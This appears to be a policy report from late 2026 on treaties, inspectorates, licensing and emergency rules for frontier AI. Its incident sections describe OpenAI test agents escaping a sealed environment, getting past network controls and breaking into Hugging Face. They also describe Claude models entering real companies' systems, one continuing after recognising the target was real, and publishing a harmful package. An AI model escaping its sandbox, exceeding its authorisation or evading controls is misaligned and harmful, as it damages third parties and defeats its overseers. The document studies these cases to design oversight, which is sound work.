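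A state under inspection can often choose which inspectors to admit. Under ordinary nuclear inspection agreements, the agency needs the government's acceptance of each one. In September 2023 Iran used its legal right to withdraw acceptance of several experienced inspectors, about a third of the core group assigned to the country, according to the agency. The Chemical Weapons Convention is stricter, because a state cannot remove people from an inspection team after receiving notice of the inspection. An AI treaty could use the same rule and cap the number of inspectors a state may reject in advance. Teams of mixed nationality would also reduce suspicion that inspectors serve their own governments.

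Hélène Landemore, a political scientist at Yale, wants a reviewer that is independent of governments and companies. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), she and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, propose a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity. Members of such assemblies are usually ordinary people chosen by lot, who can question experts and have time to deliberate.

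Landemore and Tang compare the AI race to a stag hunt, which succeeds only if every hunter stays at his post. They argue that each laboratory and government would prefer a shared slowdown but races ahead because it fears that the others will. They therefore want verification and a witness whom all sides believe. On 12 September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI each promised to give independent evaluators access like an employee's. Landemore and Tang welcome this as a start on verification, but doubt that evaluators engaged by the companies and applying the companies' own risk thresholds could reassure a rival government.

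Critics can object that people chosen by lot cannot judge a frontier model. They would depend on the experts who briefed them, so whoever picked the experts would gain influence. Defenders can answer that jurors handle expert evidence in criminal trials, and that deciding how much risk is acceptable is not a technical question. A lottery in China or any other authoritarian state would be more difficult, because it would need the government's cooperation. Citizens who had to go home afterwards might not feel free to speak.

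Assemblies are also slow. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* responds that an assembly could set limits on what officials may do in an emergency and later review whether they kept to them. In Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore writes that, given a few years, she would hold deliberations in as many countries as possible, leading to a global assembly, but "we may not have that much time". A smaller global assembly is feasible. In 2021, one made up of 100 people chosen by lottery met online and presented its conclusions at the Glasgow climate conference, although no government had to act on them.

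The three models suit different jobs. Only professional inspectors could examine a company's systems week after week. A citizens' assembly would have a better claim to say which risks the public should bear. Governments already sit on the council, where they vote on how to respond to the findings.

### Paying for technical staff

The UN would struggle to fund inspectors from its own budget. For 2026 the General Assembly approved a regular budget of about 3.45 billion dollars, down from 3.72 billion the year before, and cut roughly 2,900 posts. At the end of 2025 members owed a record 1.57 billion dollars in unpaid dues, and the United States owed most of it. In January 2026 Guterres warned members of an "imminent financial collapse". When cash is short the UN freezes hiring, which would especially hurt an office that had not yet recruited its experts.

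The scientific panel has already faced this problem. Its resolution offers UN support only "within existing resources" and invites voluntary contributions. The July report acknowledges that the panel could not have done its work without its donors. It lists three people for editing and drafting and two for fundraising and logistics.

Reviews like METR's would need a modest staff. METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, or roughly half a year of one person's work. At that rate, four reviews a year at each of ten companies would take about 21 full-time reviewers. If each reviewer cost 300,000 dollars a year, including overheads, the total would be a little over 6 million dollars a year. But METR was studying one question at a company that had invited it in. An inspectorate would also need its own computers, secure offices, lawyers and people to check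 data centres.

Existing inspectorates give a better idea of the full cost. The OPCW has around 500 staff and spends more than 80 million euros a year. The IAEA spends roughly 160 million euros of its regular budget on verification at more than 1,300 facilities and other sites. An AI inspectorate as expensive as the OPCW would cost 2 to 3 per cent of the UN's regular budget. That is a small share, but it equals about a third of what the Assembly has just cut.

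Pay is another problem, because frontier AI companies can offer researchers several times a UN salary. Borrowing staff from the companies would fill the posts but undermine the inspectorate's independence. A special pay scale would therefore probably be worth the resentment it caused elsewhere in the UN. The inspectorate could also bar new recruits from reviewing a former employer for a few years.

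A treaty organisation would collect its own dues, as the OPCW and the nuclear agency do, and would not share the UN's cash shortage. It would still depend on its largest contributor, as the nuclear agency depends on the United States for about a quarter of its regular budget. A levy on companies that train frontier models would reduce this dependence. If a dozen companies split an annual bill of 100 million dollars equally, each would pay about 8 million, which is small compared with the cost of a large training run.

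The treaty would have to fix the rate of the levy that funds the inspectorate, and a company would pay the same whether its model passed or failed. The levy should not depend on how many models the inspectorate approves, or the inspectorate would have a financial reason to approve more.

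## What a binding limit on AI deployment must contain

In late 2026 AI companies were making safety promises that no court could enforce, so a company that broke one would embarrass itself but might break no law. At the end of September, after a White House meeting, executives signed an accord to "self-police", which Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026) describes as "morally binding". Six weeks later OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed President Macron's Paris Call and promised shutdown mechanisms. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks the Paris text lacks enforcement power.

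A binding limit needs a treaty, national laws and a regulator. The treaty gives governments a duty, which national laws pass on to companies. The regulator grants or refuses a licence based on the evidence, monitors what happens after deployment and defends its decision if someone appeals. For example, a rule could forbid anyone to deploy a model that can break into protected computer networks by itself unless independent testers have found that its safeguards work.

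### From the treaty to the server room

Under the treaty, each member would promise to stop anyone in its jurisdiction, including companies, from deploying such a model without a licence. Including companies matters because the first binding treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's convention, which opened for signature in September 2024, lets each government either apply the treaty's duties to private companies or address the risks from them in some other way. A government can therefore comply while requiring little of the firms that build the models. According to Xinhua, Guterres told the Security Council on 24 November that accountability must reach those firms.

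Each member then has to write the duty into its own law, with penalties, which can take years. The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997. Congress passed the act that carried it out in October 1998, and international inspectors first visited a commercial American chemical plant in 2000. The United States also reserved the right to refuse an inspection on national security grounds and barred inspectors from sending samples abroad for analysis. Scher and colleagues cite the 1998 act as a precedent for AI, along with the changes Congress made to the Clean Air Act after the Montreal Protocol.

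The regulator applies the law to a particular company. It can ban a system outright, which suits one with authority to launch nuclear weapons, or license it on conditions, which suits a model with both good and bad uses. A useful licence names the version of the model, the tools it may use and who may run it. Aguirre wants a licensing system that requires companies to guarantee safety before they develop a model and again before they release it. Without licensing, each company decides for itself whether it has met the standard, as several leading companies already do under their internal rules. OpenAI's policy requires it to "halt further development" of a model with a critical level of cyberattack capability until it has specified adequate safeguards, but OpenAI also sets the level, runs the tests and judges the results.

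The limit must also specify who bears the burden of proof. AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), which three campaign groups issued during the General Assembly, calls for an authority that would make developers demonstrate that their most capable systems meet safety requirements. Medicines regulators also put the burden on the company. If the regulator had to prove danger instead, a model that nobody had tested properly could go straight into use. For the rule on network attacks, the evidence should come from testers the company did not choose, who would test the exact version it planned to run, with its safeguards on and then off.

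A licence describes a model as it was on one day, so the regulator also needs logs, incident reports and the power to test again. Two arms treaties show the value of such checks. The Biological Weapons Convention bans a whole class of weapons but has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a secret programme in breach of it until defectors exposed the work, as Wasil and colleagues recount. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors have overseen the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 72,000 tonnes. Syria still used chemical weapons after joining, so inspection did not prevent every violation, but it gave other governments much better evidence than rumours.

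The limit should include a right of appeal, which would protect the licensing system as well as the companies. A regulator can misread a test, and a rival government could use the treaty to hold back a foreign competitor. If a company could not challenge a refusal, national courts might well strike down the whole licensing system. The company should be able to appeal to a national court, and a government that thinks another member's licence is too lax should be able to ask a tribunal under the treaty to review it. A refusal should stand during the appeal, because otherwise a company could deploy its model simply by suing. The ruling should be due within perhaps 30 days.

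### Which systems the rule covers

A regulator cannot examine every chatbot, so the law has to say which systems need a licence.

| What the definition uses | How an inspector could check it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Chip, power and training records | Smaller models that better methods have made just as capable |
| Tested capability | Tests of the finished model | Abilities that the testers fail to bring out |
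| Type of use | Contracts, logs and complaints | Uses that the operator hides |
| Degree of autonomy | Network access, permissions and the number of steps between human approvals | Tools and permissions that someone adds later |

An advantage of compute is that a company knows the figure, at least roughly, before it starts training. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capability, but they use compute as a substitute because nobody can yet predict with confidence what a model will be able to do. Existing laws also use compute. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and a 2025 California law on frontier models applies above 10²⁶.

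But the threshold goes out of date quickly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of capability fall by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 10²⁴ in a little over four years, and an unchanged threshold would no longer cover it.

A limit on what a system can do is closer to the danger itself. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, the 2025 appeal run by CeSIA and The Future Society, includes among its examples a limit on "autonomous full kill-chain attacks", in which an AI system carries out every stage of a cyberattack itself. Testers could build a copy of an electricity company's network and see whether the model gets in. If it does, they know it has the capability. If it fails, it may still have the capability, because the testers may have given it poor tools or stopped too soon, or the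 model may have behaved differently because it was under test. In the call that the Office of the President of the Republic of Finland published in September, leaders wrote that capable systems had recently been "circumventing testing safeguards".

Rules about types of use are the easiest to explain to a parliament, and governments have agreed on a few. In 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. These rules are less effective for a general-purpose model, because the same model can fix one hospital's software and attack another hospital.

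Autonomy is the criterion that bears most directly on machine speed. An inspector can find out whether an agent has access to outside networks, whether it can start copies of itself, and how many steps it takes before a person has to approve one. But an engineer can change all three in a minute. It would probably be best to combine the criteria, so that compute determines which models a company must report, tests determine which of those need a licence, and the licence limits use and autonomy.

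### Internal models, open weights, modifications and armies

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 were taking part in an OpenAI test run. A rule that applied only when a company released a model to the public would not have covered them. AI Safety Connect therefore wants the safety requirements to apply also to "internal deployment". Current law covers internal deployment only in part. The EU's AI Act largely leaves out models that a company uses only for internal processes. The Californian law requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use.

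Nobody can test a model without running it, so a law that requires a licence for internal use would have to allow tests before the licence, on computers cut off from the outside world. After the Hugging Face incident, it would be unwise to take a company's word that the computers are cut off. Inspectors should probably check the test environment before they check the model.

Internal use of AI can also speed up AI research. AI Safety Connect's main demand is a limit on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that makes itself or its successors more capable, until companies can do it safely. Aguirre wants a halt. Neither demand includes a measurement that a court could use. METR's estimate for Anthropic ranged from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate, so if the law set the limit at 2, the company and the regulator could both cite the estimate in their favor. A rule restricting what AI agents may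 do, such as barring them from starting a large training run without a named person's approval, would be easier to apply but would catch less.

Models whose weights anyone can download are harder still to regulate. Once the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are on thousands of private computers, no regulator can recall them. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models in mid-2025 that exceeded their proposed training cap. They concluded that people would keep using those with open weights regardless of any treaty, although governments could still prevent large modifications. New models therefore have to be checked before their weights are published. The check should include an attempt to remove the safeguards, because someone will surely try this within days of the release. Strict rules on open models would, however, limit researchers' and poorer countries' access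 to AI that no foreign company can switch off.

Later modifications can turn a licensed model into a different one. The draft treaty bans further training of existing models above 10²³ operations, a tenth of its cap for new models. The European Commission's guidelines treat a firm that modifies a model as its new provider if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. Neither rule covers changes that involve no training. Scher and colleagues admit that a new way of prompting could make an old model perform much better, and new tools could have the same effect. A licence could list the changes that require a new test, including access to new kinds of tools, and require a retest every few months regardless.

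Governments usually want to exempt their armed forces from such rules. The EU's AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. A treaty with a similar exemption could end up limiting nothing, because a ministry could call any model a defence project. Scher and colleagues include military data centres but propose lighter checks there, with more automatic equipment and less access for foreign inspectors. They concede that other members might find this unfair. A treaty could also apply its training limits to everyone while restricting only a few military uses, starting with nuclear launch. That would leave much military AI unregulated, but countries with the largest armies might not join a treaty with a broader rule.

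### A cap on training or a list of prohibitions

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty mostly limits how people build AI, and has little to say about how they use the models that already exist. Apart from exceptions for uses such as medical technology, its rules depend on the number of operations in a training run:

- Above 10²⁴ operations, training is illegal.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer must first hand over its code, its data and an estimate of the operations, and then needs approval from American and Chinese inspectors.
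- Below 10²², anyone may train without permission.

The cap is very low. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone could download in 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times the cap. Scher and colleagues set it low to allow for improvements in training methods, and they would also ban research into such improvements.

The draft supports the cap with controls on hardware. Any group of chips with more computing capacity or memory than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to be in a declared facility. Governments would have 120 days to find these chips and register their type, number and location, with serial numbers where possible. They would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Anyone who exceeded the limits without permission would be presumed to have aimed to create superintelligence, so nobody would have to prove the developer's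 intent.

The 2025 call starts from the harm instead. Its organisers give examples of uses and behaviours that could be prohibited, without endorsing any particular prohibition. The uses include social scoring, nuclear launch decisions by AI and weapons that kill without meaningful human control. The behaviours include self-replication without human authorisation and helping someone to develop weapons of mass destruction. The organisers also outline possible enforcement through a treaty, national regulators that license and audit companies, and an international technical body that verifies compliance.

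Governments would give up much less by accepting such a list, because few of them would openly defend the things on it. The training cap would force the United States and China to give up the next generation of models, and Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for this does not exist. An inspector would still find the cap much easier to apply, because it sets a numerical limit of 10²⁴ operations per training run. The call's example of AI systems that significantly improve themselves "without explicit human authorization" does not define what counts as significant, and a manager could give the authorization by signing a form. A workable treaty would probably use the list to state what it is meant to prevent, and use thresholds and tests to decide whom to inspect.

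The call set a deadline of the end of 2026 for a full agreement. Its organisers also described a more modest result, either a General Assembly resolution that welcomed a set of red lines and invited negotiations, or a statement by willing ministers that opened talks on a treaty. By early December governments seem to have done neither, and they will almost certainly miss the deadline for the full agreement.

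It has had some influence on what officials say. On 7 September, Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, asked for agreed red lines, common safety limits and independent verification, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026). By AI Safety Connect's count, more than 27 heads of state and government had signed the Finnish-led call within days of its launch, but it sets no binding limits. Canada's government was among those that joined the Paris Call in November, according to *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* (Nichols, 2026). The drafting work on autonomous weapons is the closest thing to a negotiation on any item on the list.

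The organisers also held six workshops in five countries. They report that the same six subjects came up every time:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyberattacks
- autonomous weapons
- mass manipulation
- children's safety

This is useful to a drafter, although people who attend a workshop on red lines are more likely than most to want them. On 24 September, a year after the launch, CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect were still urging governments to start negotiating thresholds and an authority to verify them.

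### How inspectors could check

Verification would start with the chips, because they are physical objects that few companies can make. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print them. A register could follow each new chip from the factory to the data centre. Hatz found that several proposals treat chips like uranium and plutonium in nuclear treaties, as a scarce input that outsiders can control. She also reports the complaint that letting a club of advanced countries control the supply could widen the gap between them and other countries.

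Chips sold before the register began are a bigger problem. Scher and colleagues think that a data centre with 100,000 H100s is hard to hide and that intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about one with 1,000, and they expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. A register therefore looks feasible now only for the largest sites.

At a declared data centre, inspectors would compare the chips with the register and look for signs of what the chips were doing. Training requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished model does, so slow cables between them can largely limit a site to running models. Power meters and cameras would help, and inspectors could rerun a sample of the declared work to check the results against the operator's records. The nuclear agency already carries out continuous monitoring, using more than 1,400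 cameras and 23,000 seals.

Checks built into the chips themselves would spare companies many of these visits, but they are still a research project. Scher and colleagues rely on a 2024 estimate that developing versions that could resist a capable government would take two to five years, and they knew of no significant progress more than a year later. They think that until such chips exist, inspectors would have to stay on site or the operator would have to switch its chips off.

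Chip records cannot show what a finished model can do, so somebody has to test it. METR's work at Anthropic showed that outsiders can examine a frontier company for weeks if the company lets them in. AI Safety Connect wants auditors rather than companies to decide what to test, and wants auditors to be free to publish what they find. It cites minimum conditions for evaluators inside companies, which more than 200 experts have signed. The access rules could therefore go into a treaty soon. The tests are less mature, because they can show that a model has a dangerous ability but cannot yet prove that it lacks one.

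Incident reports cover what the tests missed. A treaty would need to define a serious incident, specify who must report it and set a deadline. California's law gives developers 15 days for most critical incidents and 24 hours where someone's life is in imminent danger. Fifteen days would be far too long if an agent were spreading from one country's networks to another's. The definition should also include near misses, such as an agent that left its test environment but did no damage, because companies could otherwise keep the most useful warnings to themselves. No common international standard exists, and AI Safety Connect asks governments to set one as soon as possible.

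Employees may notice violations that leave no trace in any of these records. Exiles and defectors have a good record of exposing secret programmes. Wasil and colleagues note that an Iranian opposition group revealed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, before the agency's inspectors found the breaches. The draft treaty would forbid retaliation against whistleblowers, cancel any confidentiality agreement that stopped them from reporting a violation, offer them and their families asylum, and let them report anonymously. Anonymity may be hard to preserve. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the leading AI companies at about 5,000 people, and only a handful might know about a particular secret project. Governments could adopt these protections at once without any new technology, though it is hard to imagine an authoritarian state honouring them.

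### Why chip counts reveal more about training than about use

Suppose a company trains a model with 10²⁶ operations, on chips that each deliver 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. That is about 40 per cent of an H100's rated speed. In 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, one chip performs about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations:

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 29,000 chips

A cluster of that size uses a lot of electricity and would be hard to conceal from an intelligence service.

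Suppose the finished model has a trillion parameters, each stored in one byte. It would take up about 1,000 gigabytes, which fits in the 1,280 gigabytes of memory on 16 H100s. Those 16 chips, which cost around 500,000 dollars in 2025, could run a copy of the model, although they would have needed almost 500 years to train it. A cluster of that size would also be just small enough to stay off the draft treaty's register. The original 29,000 chips could run about 1,800 copies at once.

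Even for training, the check gets weaker with time. If the number of operations needed falls by two-thirds each year, a company could train an equally capable model three years later with about 1,100 chips in the same 100 days. At roughly that number, Scher and colleagues become unsure that anyone would find the chips. They could treat running models as the lesser problem because, in August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem able to advance AI research much. METR's findings at Anthropic a year later cast doubt on that assumption. A limit on deployment therefore has to rely mainly on tests, logs and people with access to the company, which are the parts of verification researchers understand least.

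### Two draft clauses

Diplomats in a hurry might agree on a sentence like this one:

> Members shall take appropriate measures to ensure that advanced AI systems remain under meaningful human control.

Every government could claim to comply, because the clause does not say which systems are advanced, what a measure must achieve or who decides. A clause that inspectors could check would have to be longer and less elegant:

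> Each member shall prohibit anyone under its jurisdiction from giving a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations access to outside networks unless the inspectorate has tested that version and found that (a) the model completed no attack in the standard network test and (b) the operator stopped every running copy within 60 seconds of an order. This prohibition also applies inside the company that trained the model. The operator shall obtain a new test after any further training that uses more than 10²³ operations, and shall report any unauthorised entry into another party's computers within 24 hours of discovering it.

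Inspectors could estimate the number of operations from chip and training records, identify the version by a digital fingerprint and time the shutdown with a stopwatch. The quality of the network test would depend on the skill of its designers, and the council would have to lower the 10²⁵ threshold regularly. The shutdown condition would also prevent companies from releasing the weights of covered models, because a company cannot stop copies that strangers have downloaded. China, whose companies publish many of the strongest open models, would probably object.

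## Acting in time when AI systems work faster than a council can meet

A council of governments can meet within a day if its members are alarmed enough. The table compares some fast responses by three existing councils with the timing of AI incidents in 2026.

| Event | Time taken |
|---|---|
| Security Council condemns Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, 1990 | About half a day, with sanctions four days later |
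| IAEA board meets after American air strikes on Iran, June 2025 | 1 day |
| IAEA board passes a resolution on Russia's invasion of Ukraine, 2022 | 7 days |
| Chemical weapons council can stop a challenge inspection | 12 hours, but inspectors may wait 108 hours after arrival to enter the site |
| Harmful software from an Anthropic model stays on a public registry | About 1 hour |
| OpenAI agents remain inside Hugging Face's systems | About 2.5 days |
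| OpenAI agents reach the internet before the alert that exposes them | 11 days |
| Anthropic discovers a break-in by one of its models in January | About 7 months |

An incident that lasts an hour is over before any of these councils could start a meeting. The Hugging Face break-in lasted long enough for the Security Council to meet and vote, since Article 28 of the Charter requires every Council member to keep a representative at UN headquarters at all times. But nobody could have called the meeting, because neither company yet understood what was happening. The Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI on 23 September, about ten weeks later, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

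### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

The agents were taking tests of how well a model can attack software. They were supposed to work in a sealed environment, but some agents in OpenAI's training runs had already got onto the internet on 26 May. An internal team noticed some of this at about that time. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents probing OpenAI's research network. On-call staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity test and advised that the test did not have to stop, according to OpenAI's technical report.

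A week later the agents overloaded an internal service until it failed. OpenAI took the service offline on 5 July, closed the holes it had found and resumed the tests on 7 July. The next day agents found another way out.

The AI systems were looking for the answers to their test and identified Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, as a possible source. They entered its production systems on Saturday 11 July, and Hugging Face cut off their access on Monday, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. By then they had copied four private collections of code and some other internal data. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of their actions between 9 and 13 July, an average of one every 22 seconds, according to skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. No human directed the individual steps, as the Independent International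 Scientific Panel on AI notes in its brief.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, with the help of AI that sorts security alerts. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an autonomous attacker, but the company could not identify the model behind it. Hugging Face had already gone to the local police, according to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026). On 17 July OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

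OpenAI got its own alert on 19 July, when agents were again attacking its internal network. The next day its investigators found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, told Hugging Face and began containing the agents. OpenAI informed the public on 21 July. It stopped all training and use of the main model involved on 25 July, and shut down another version from the same family on 29 July. It had no duty to inform any international body, because none is responsible for receiving such reports.

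The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI concluded that the immediate lesson was that basic security had been neglected, but that the deeper problem was "not only a question of speed". It worries that agents may learn to understand safeguards and plan around them. The alert of 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, supports the complaint by Tucker and colleagues about corporate oversight, because people at OpenAI had the warning and the power to stop the test but decided it could go on.

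In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI still calls this the most severe activity of its kind that it has found from its models. On 23 September Australia's prime minister disclosed another case that affected outsiders, in which an OpenAI agent had got into a government health statistics database.

### The four incidents at Anthropic

Anthropic started looking for similar cases on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day, identified three break-ins the next day and sent notices to the affected organisations on 27 July. The two it managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company had told its Claude models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake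 in an outside partner's test environment had left them connected.

In four test runs, one model entered the systems of a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It reached a database with several hundred rows of live data, and continued after recognising that the company was real. A second model published a harmful software package, which 15 real computers downloaded and ran. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that computer to get further into the company's systems. A third model broke into a company's web application, recognised that its target was real and stopped on its own.

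The first search missed a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic found it in August and disclosed it on 9 September. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds that a search of some 481 million records turned up no other case as serious. (The UK's AI Security Institute reported a separate incident on 4 August, in which a Claude model with deliberate internet access took unauthorised actions during a test, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).)

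In July Anthropic saw its first three cases mainly as operational failures. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that by September the company was also concerned about reckless behaviour by the model that had published the package.

In these five cases, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic caught its agents while they were inside other organisations' systems. Hugging Face expelled the OpenAI agents itself. The registry's security software automatically removed the harmful package after about an hour. Anthropic found its cases only because OpenAI had published its own, which is a good argument for making incident reports compulsory. The UN panel also says that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern.

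### What finance learned about fast machines

Stock exchanges have dealt with automated systems that act faster than their supervisors can for longer than AI companies have. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour, in what is now called the flash crash. A large investor had started an automated programme to sell about 4.1 billion dollars' worth of futures, contracts whose value follows the main share index. Other programs bought these contracts and quickly sold them on to each other. The price of the futures fell by more than 5 per cent in four and a half minutes.

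At 2:45:28 p.m. an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange stopped trading in these contracts for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to rise. The American market regulators concluded that the pause had eased the pressure to sell and given buyers time to return. The market might have turned anyway, but no committee could have acted within five seconds.

The pause covered only the futures market. Many individual shares kept falling afterwards, and shares in the consulting firm Accenture briefly sold for one cent. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. An AI body could face the same problem if it stopped an agent at one company while copies of it, or other agents using the same stolen passwords, kept running elsewhere.

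On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a large American trading firm, lost some 460 million dollars in about 45 minutes. An engineer had failed to install new software on one of its eight servers, which then sent millions of unintended orders to the market. Before the market opened, the firm's system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but the emails were not designed as alarms and nobody acted on them. As the orders went out, staff tried to fix the fault by removing the new software from the seven working servers, which made things worse. Knight had no written procedure for such an emergency and no quick way to shut the system off. It survived only because investors rescued it, and another firm soon bought it.

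American regulators responded to the flash crash with automatic trading halts and automatic checks on orders. Since 2013, if the price of a large company's shares moves about 5 per cent from its recent average and does not return within 15 seconds, trading in those shares stops for five minutes. Trading can also halt across the whole market, as it did four times in March 2020. A rule from November 2010 makes brokers check orders before they reach the exchange and block any that exceed a preset limit or look like mistakes. Knight's checks were inadequate, and it became the first firm to pay a fine under this rule. European rules have gone further since 2018 by requiring firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality", which cancels all their open orders at once.

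The comparison with AI fails in some important ways. Every share order must go through an exchange or another trading venue, while an AI agent on the internet can take thousands of routes. Everyone can watch a share price, but no comparable number measures whether an agent is misbehaving. Exchanges can cancel a bad trade, but nobody can undo the theft of data. An AI agent can also look for a way around controls, which Knight's faulty server did not do. On 9 July, OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent from accessing the internet, and the agent then found a way past them.

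The comparison works better where AI agents have to pass through a gate, such as the software registry that removed the harmful package, cloud companies, and the services that issue passwords. Automatic halts are likely to be most useful there.

### Deciding before the emergency

Because the council may not have time to vote during an incident, it would adopt emergency rules in advance, at ordinary meetings. National regulators would write these rules into each licence, and the operator would have to show that they worked before deploying the system.

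The operator must also be able to stop the system at once. The draft clause on network access gives the operator 60 seconds to stop every running copy. OpenAI took five days after linking its agents to Hugging Face to stop all use of the main model, although it had ended the tests much sooner. The stop control should run on separate equipment that the agents cannot reach. This is difficult to ensure. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents gained administrator control of part of the company's own computing environment. OpenAI now advises companies to assume that models may attack the controls themselves.

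A pre-authorised measure is a response agreed in advance that takes effect when a defined event occurs, without a new vote. A first set might look like this:

| Defined event | What follows automatically |
|---|---|
| An agent in a sealed test connects to the outside | The operator's software stops every copy in the test and saves the records |
| An agent obtains administrator rights that nobody gave it | The software cuts the agent off and cancels the credentials it could have seen |
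| The monitoring system stops receiving records from an agent | The agent pauses until the records return |
| A victim reports traces of an unknown AI attacker | Every licensed operator searches its own records for the same traces |

The first rule would have stopped OpenAI's tests well before July, and the staff on call in June would not have had to judge whether the alert was serious. The rules must also cover restarting tests. OpenAI resumed its tests two days after taking the damaged service offline, and agents were outside again a day later. On 19 July, agents running a different model regained administrator access using material that earlier agents had left behind. An inspector should confirm that the operator has cleaned the whole environment before any model runs in it again.

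No list will cover every case, so the inspectorate also needs a duty officer, available at any hour, who can suspend a named system for up to 72 hours. Scher and colleagues let emergency changes to their rules last 30 days, but a shorter limit suits an order against one company's system, because the damage from a mistake would fall on one firm and its customers.

The council would then review the order. The nuclear agency's board met within a day in 2025, so 72 hours should be enough if members can vote remotely and absent members cannot block a decision. For a test or an internal system, the suspension could continue for up to 30 days unless 19 of the 25 members voted to end it. For a model in public use, it should lapse after 72 hours unless 13 members voted to extend it, because a long suspension could disrupt hospitals and businesses that depend on the model.

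### One incident, minute by minute

Suppose the agent that got into an electricity company's network at 3:00 a.m. and cut power to half a city by 3:04 came from a test that a company was running in another country. If the first pre-authorised measure works, there is no blackout. The agent connects to a system outside the test at 2:58, the monitoring software detects this within seconds, and every copy has stopped by 2:59, before the duty officer reads about it.

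If the monitoring fails, the other steps have to limit the damage:

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 3:00 | The agent enters the control network |
| 3:04 | Half the city loses power |
| 3:10 | The engineer on call reads the alert and sends the attacker's traces to the duty officer |
| 3:15 | The duty officer passes the traces to every licensed operator |
| 3:30 | Automatic searches end, and one operator reports a match |
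| 3:32 | The duty officer orders a suspension |
| 3:33 | The operator has stopped every copy |
| Next day | Inspectors examine the operator's records, and the council receives their first findings |
| Within 72 hours | The council decides whether the suspension continues |

The stop order comes 28 minutes too late for the first city. At the average pace of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, the agent would have time for about 90 actions before the stop and might reach a second city. The international part of the system can limit an incident like this, but only the operator's own controls could prevent it.

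Finding the operator in 20 minutes is the most optimistic assumption. OpenAI and Hugging Face took four days after the public disclosure to discover they were investigating the same attack, even though Hugging Face's investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. A compulsory search of every operator's records might have connected the two investigations almost immediately. Such a search would not find an attacker running an open-weight model on private computers. The duty officer would then have no operator to give an order to, and could only warn possible victims and ask cloud companies to cut off the machines involved.

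The duty officer's staff would also need AI models of their own. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own computers and did in hours what would usually have taken days. A treaty that kept strong open models off the market would have to give defenders another way to get them.

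### False alarms, rivals and a single switch

Anthropic's search for break-ins suggests how many false alarms automatic rules could cause. The first stage flagged 9.2 million of about 481 million records for signs of internet access, and the second stage found four incidents. If each flag had stopped a running system, there would have been more than two million stops for every real break-in.

A narrower rule would do much better. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 test runs, six of which led to a break-in. A detector that caught all six but also stopped one harmless run in a thousand would cause about 141 unnecessary stops. In a sealed test, each would waste little more than the time needed to repeat the run, so the rule would be well worth having.

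False alarms do much more harm when millions of people are using a model, and a badly chosen threshold can even create an emergency. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that closed its stock markets for the day after a 7 per cent fall. Investors hurried to sell before the market could shut, the rule closed trading twice in four days, and the regulator withdrew it. Automatic measures for public AI services should therefore start small, by cutting off one agent or one customer's account, and a person should decide whether to order a general shutdown.

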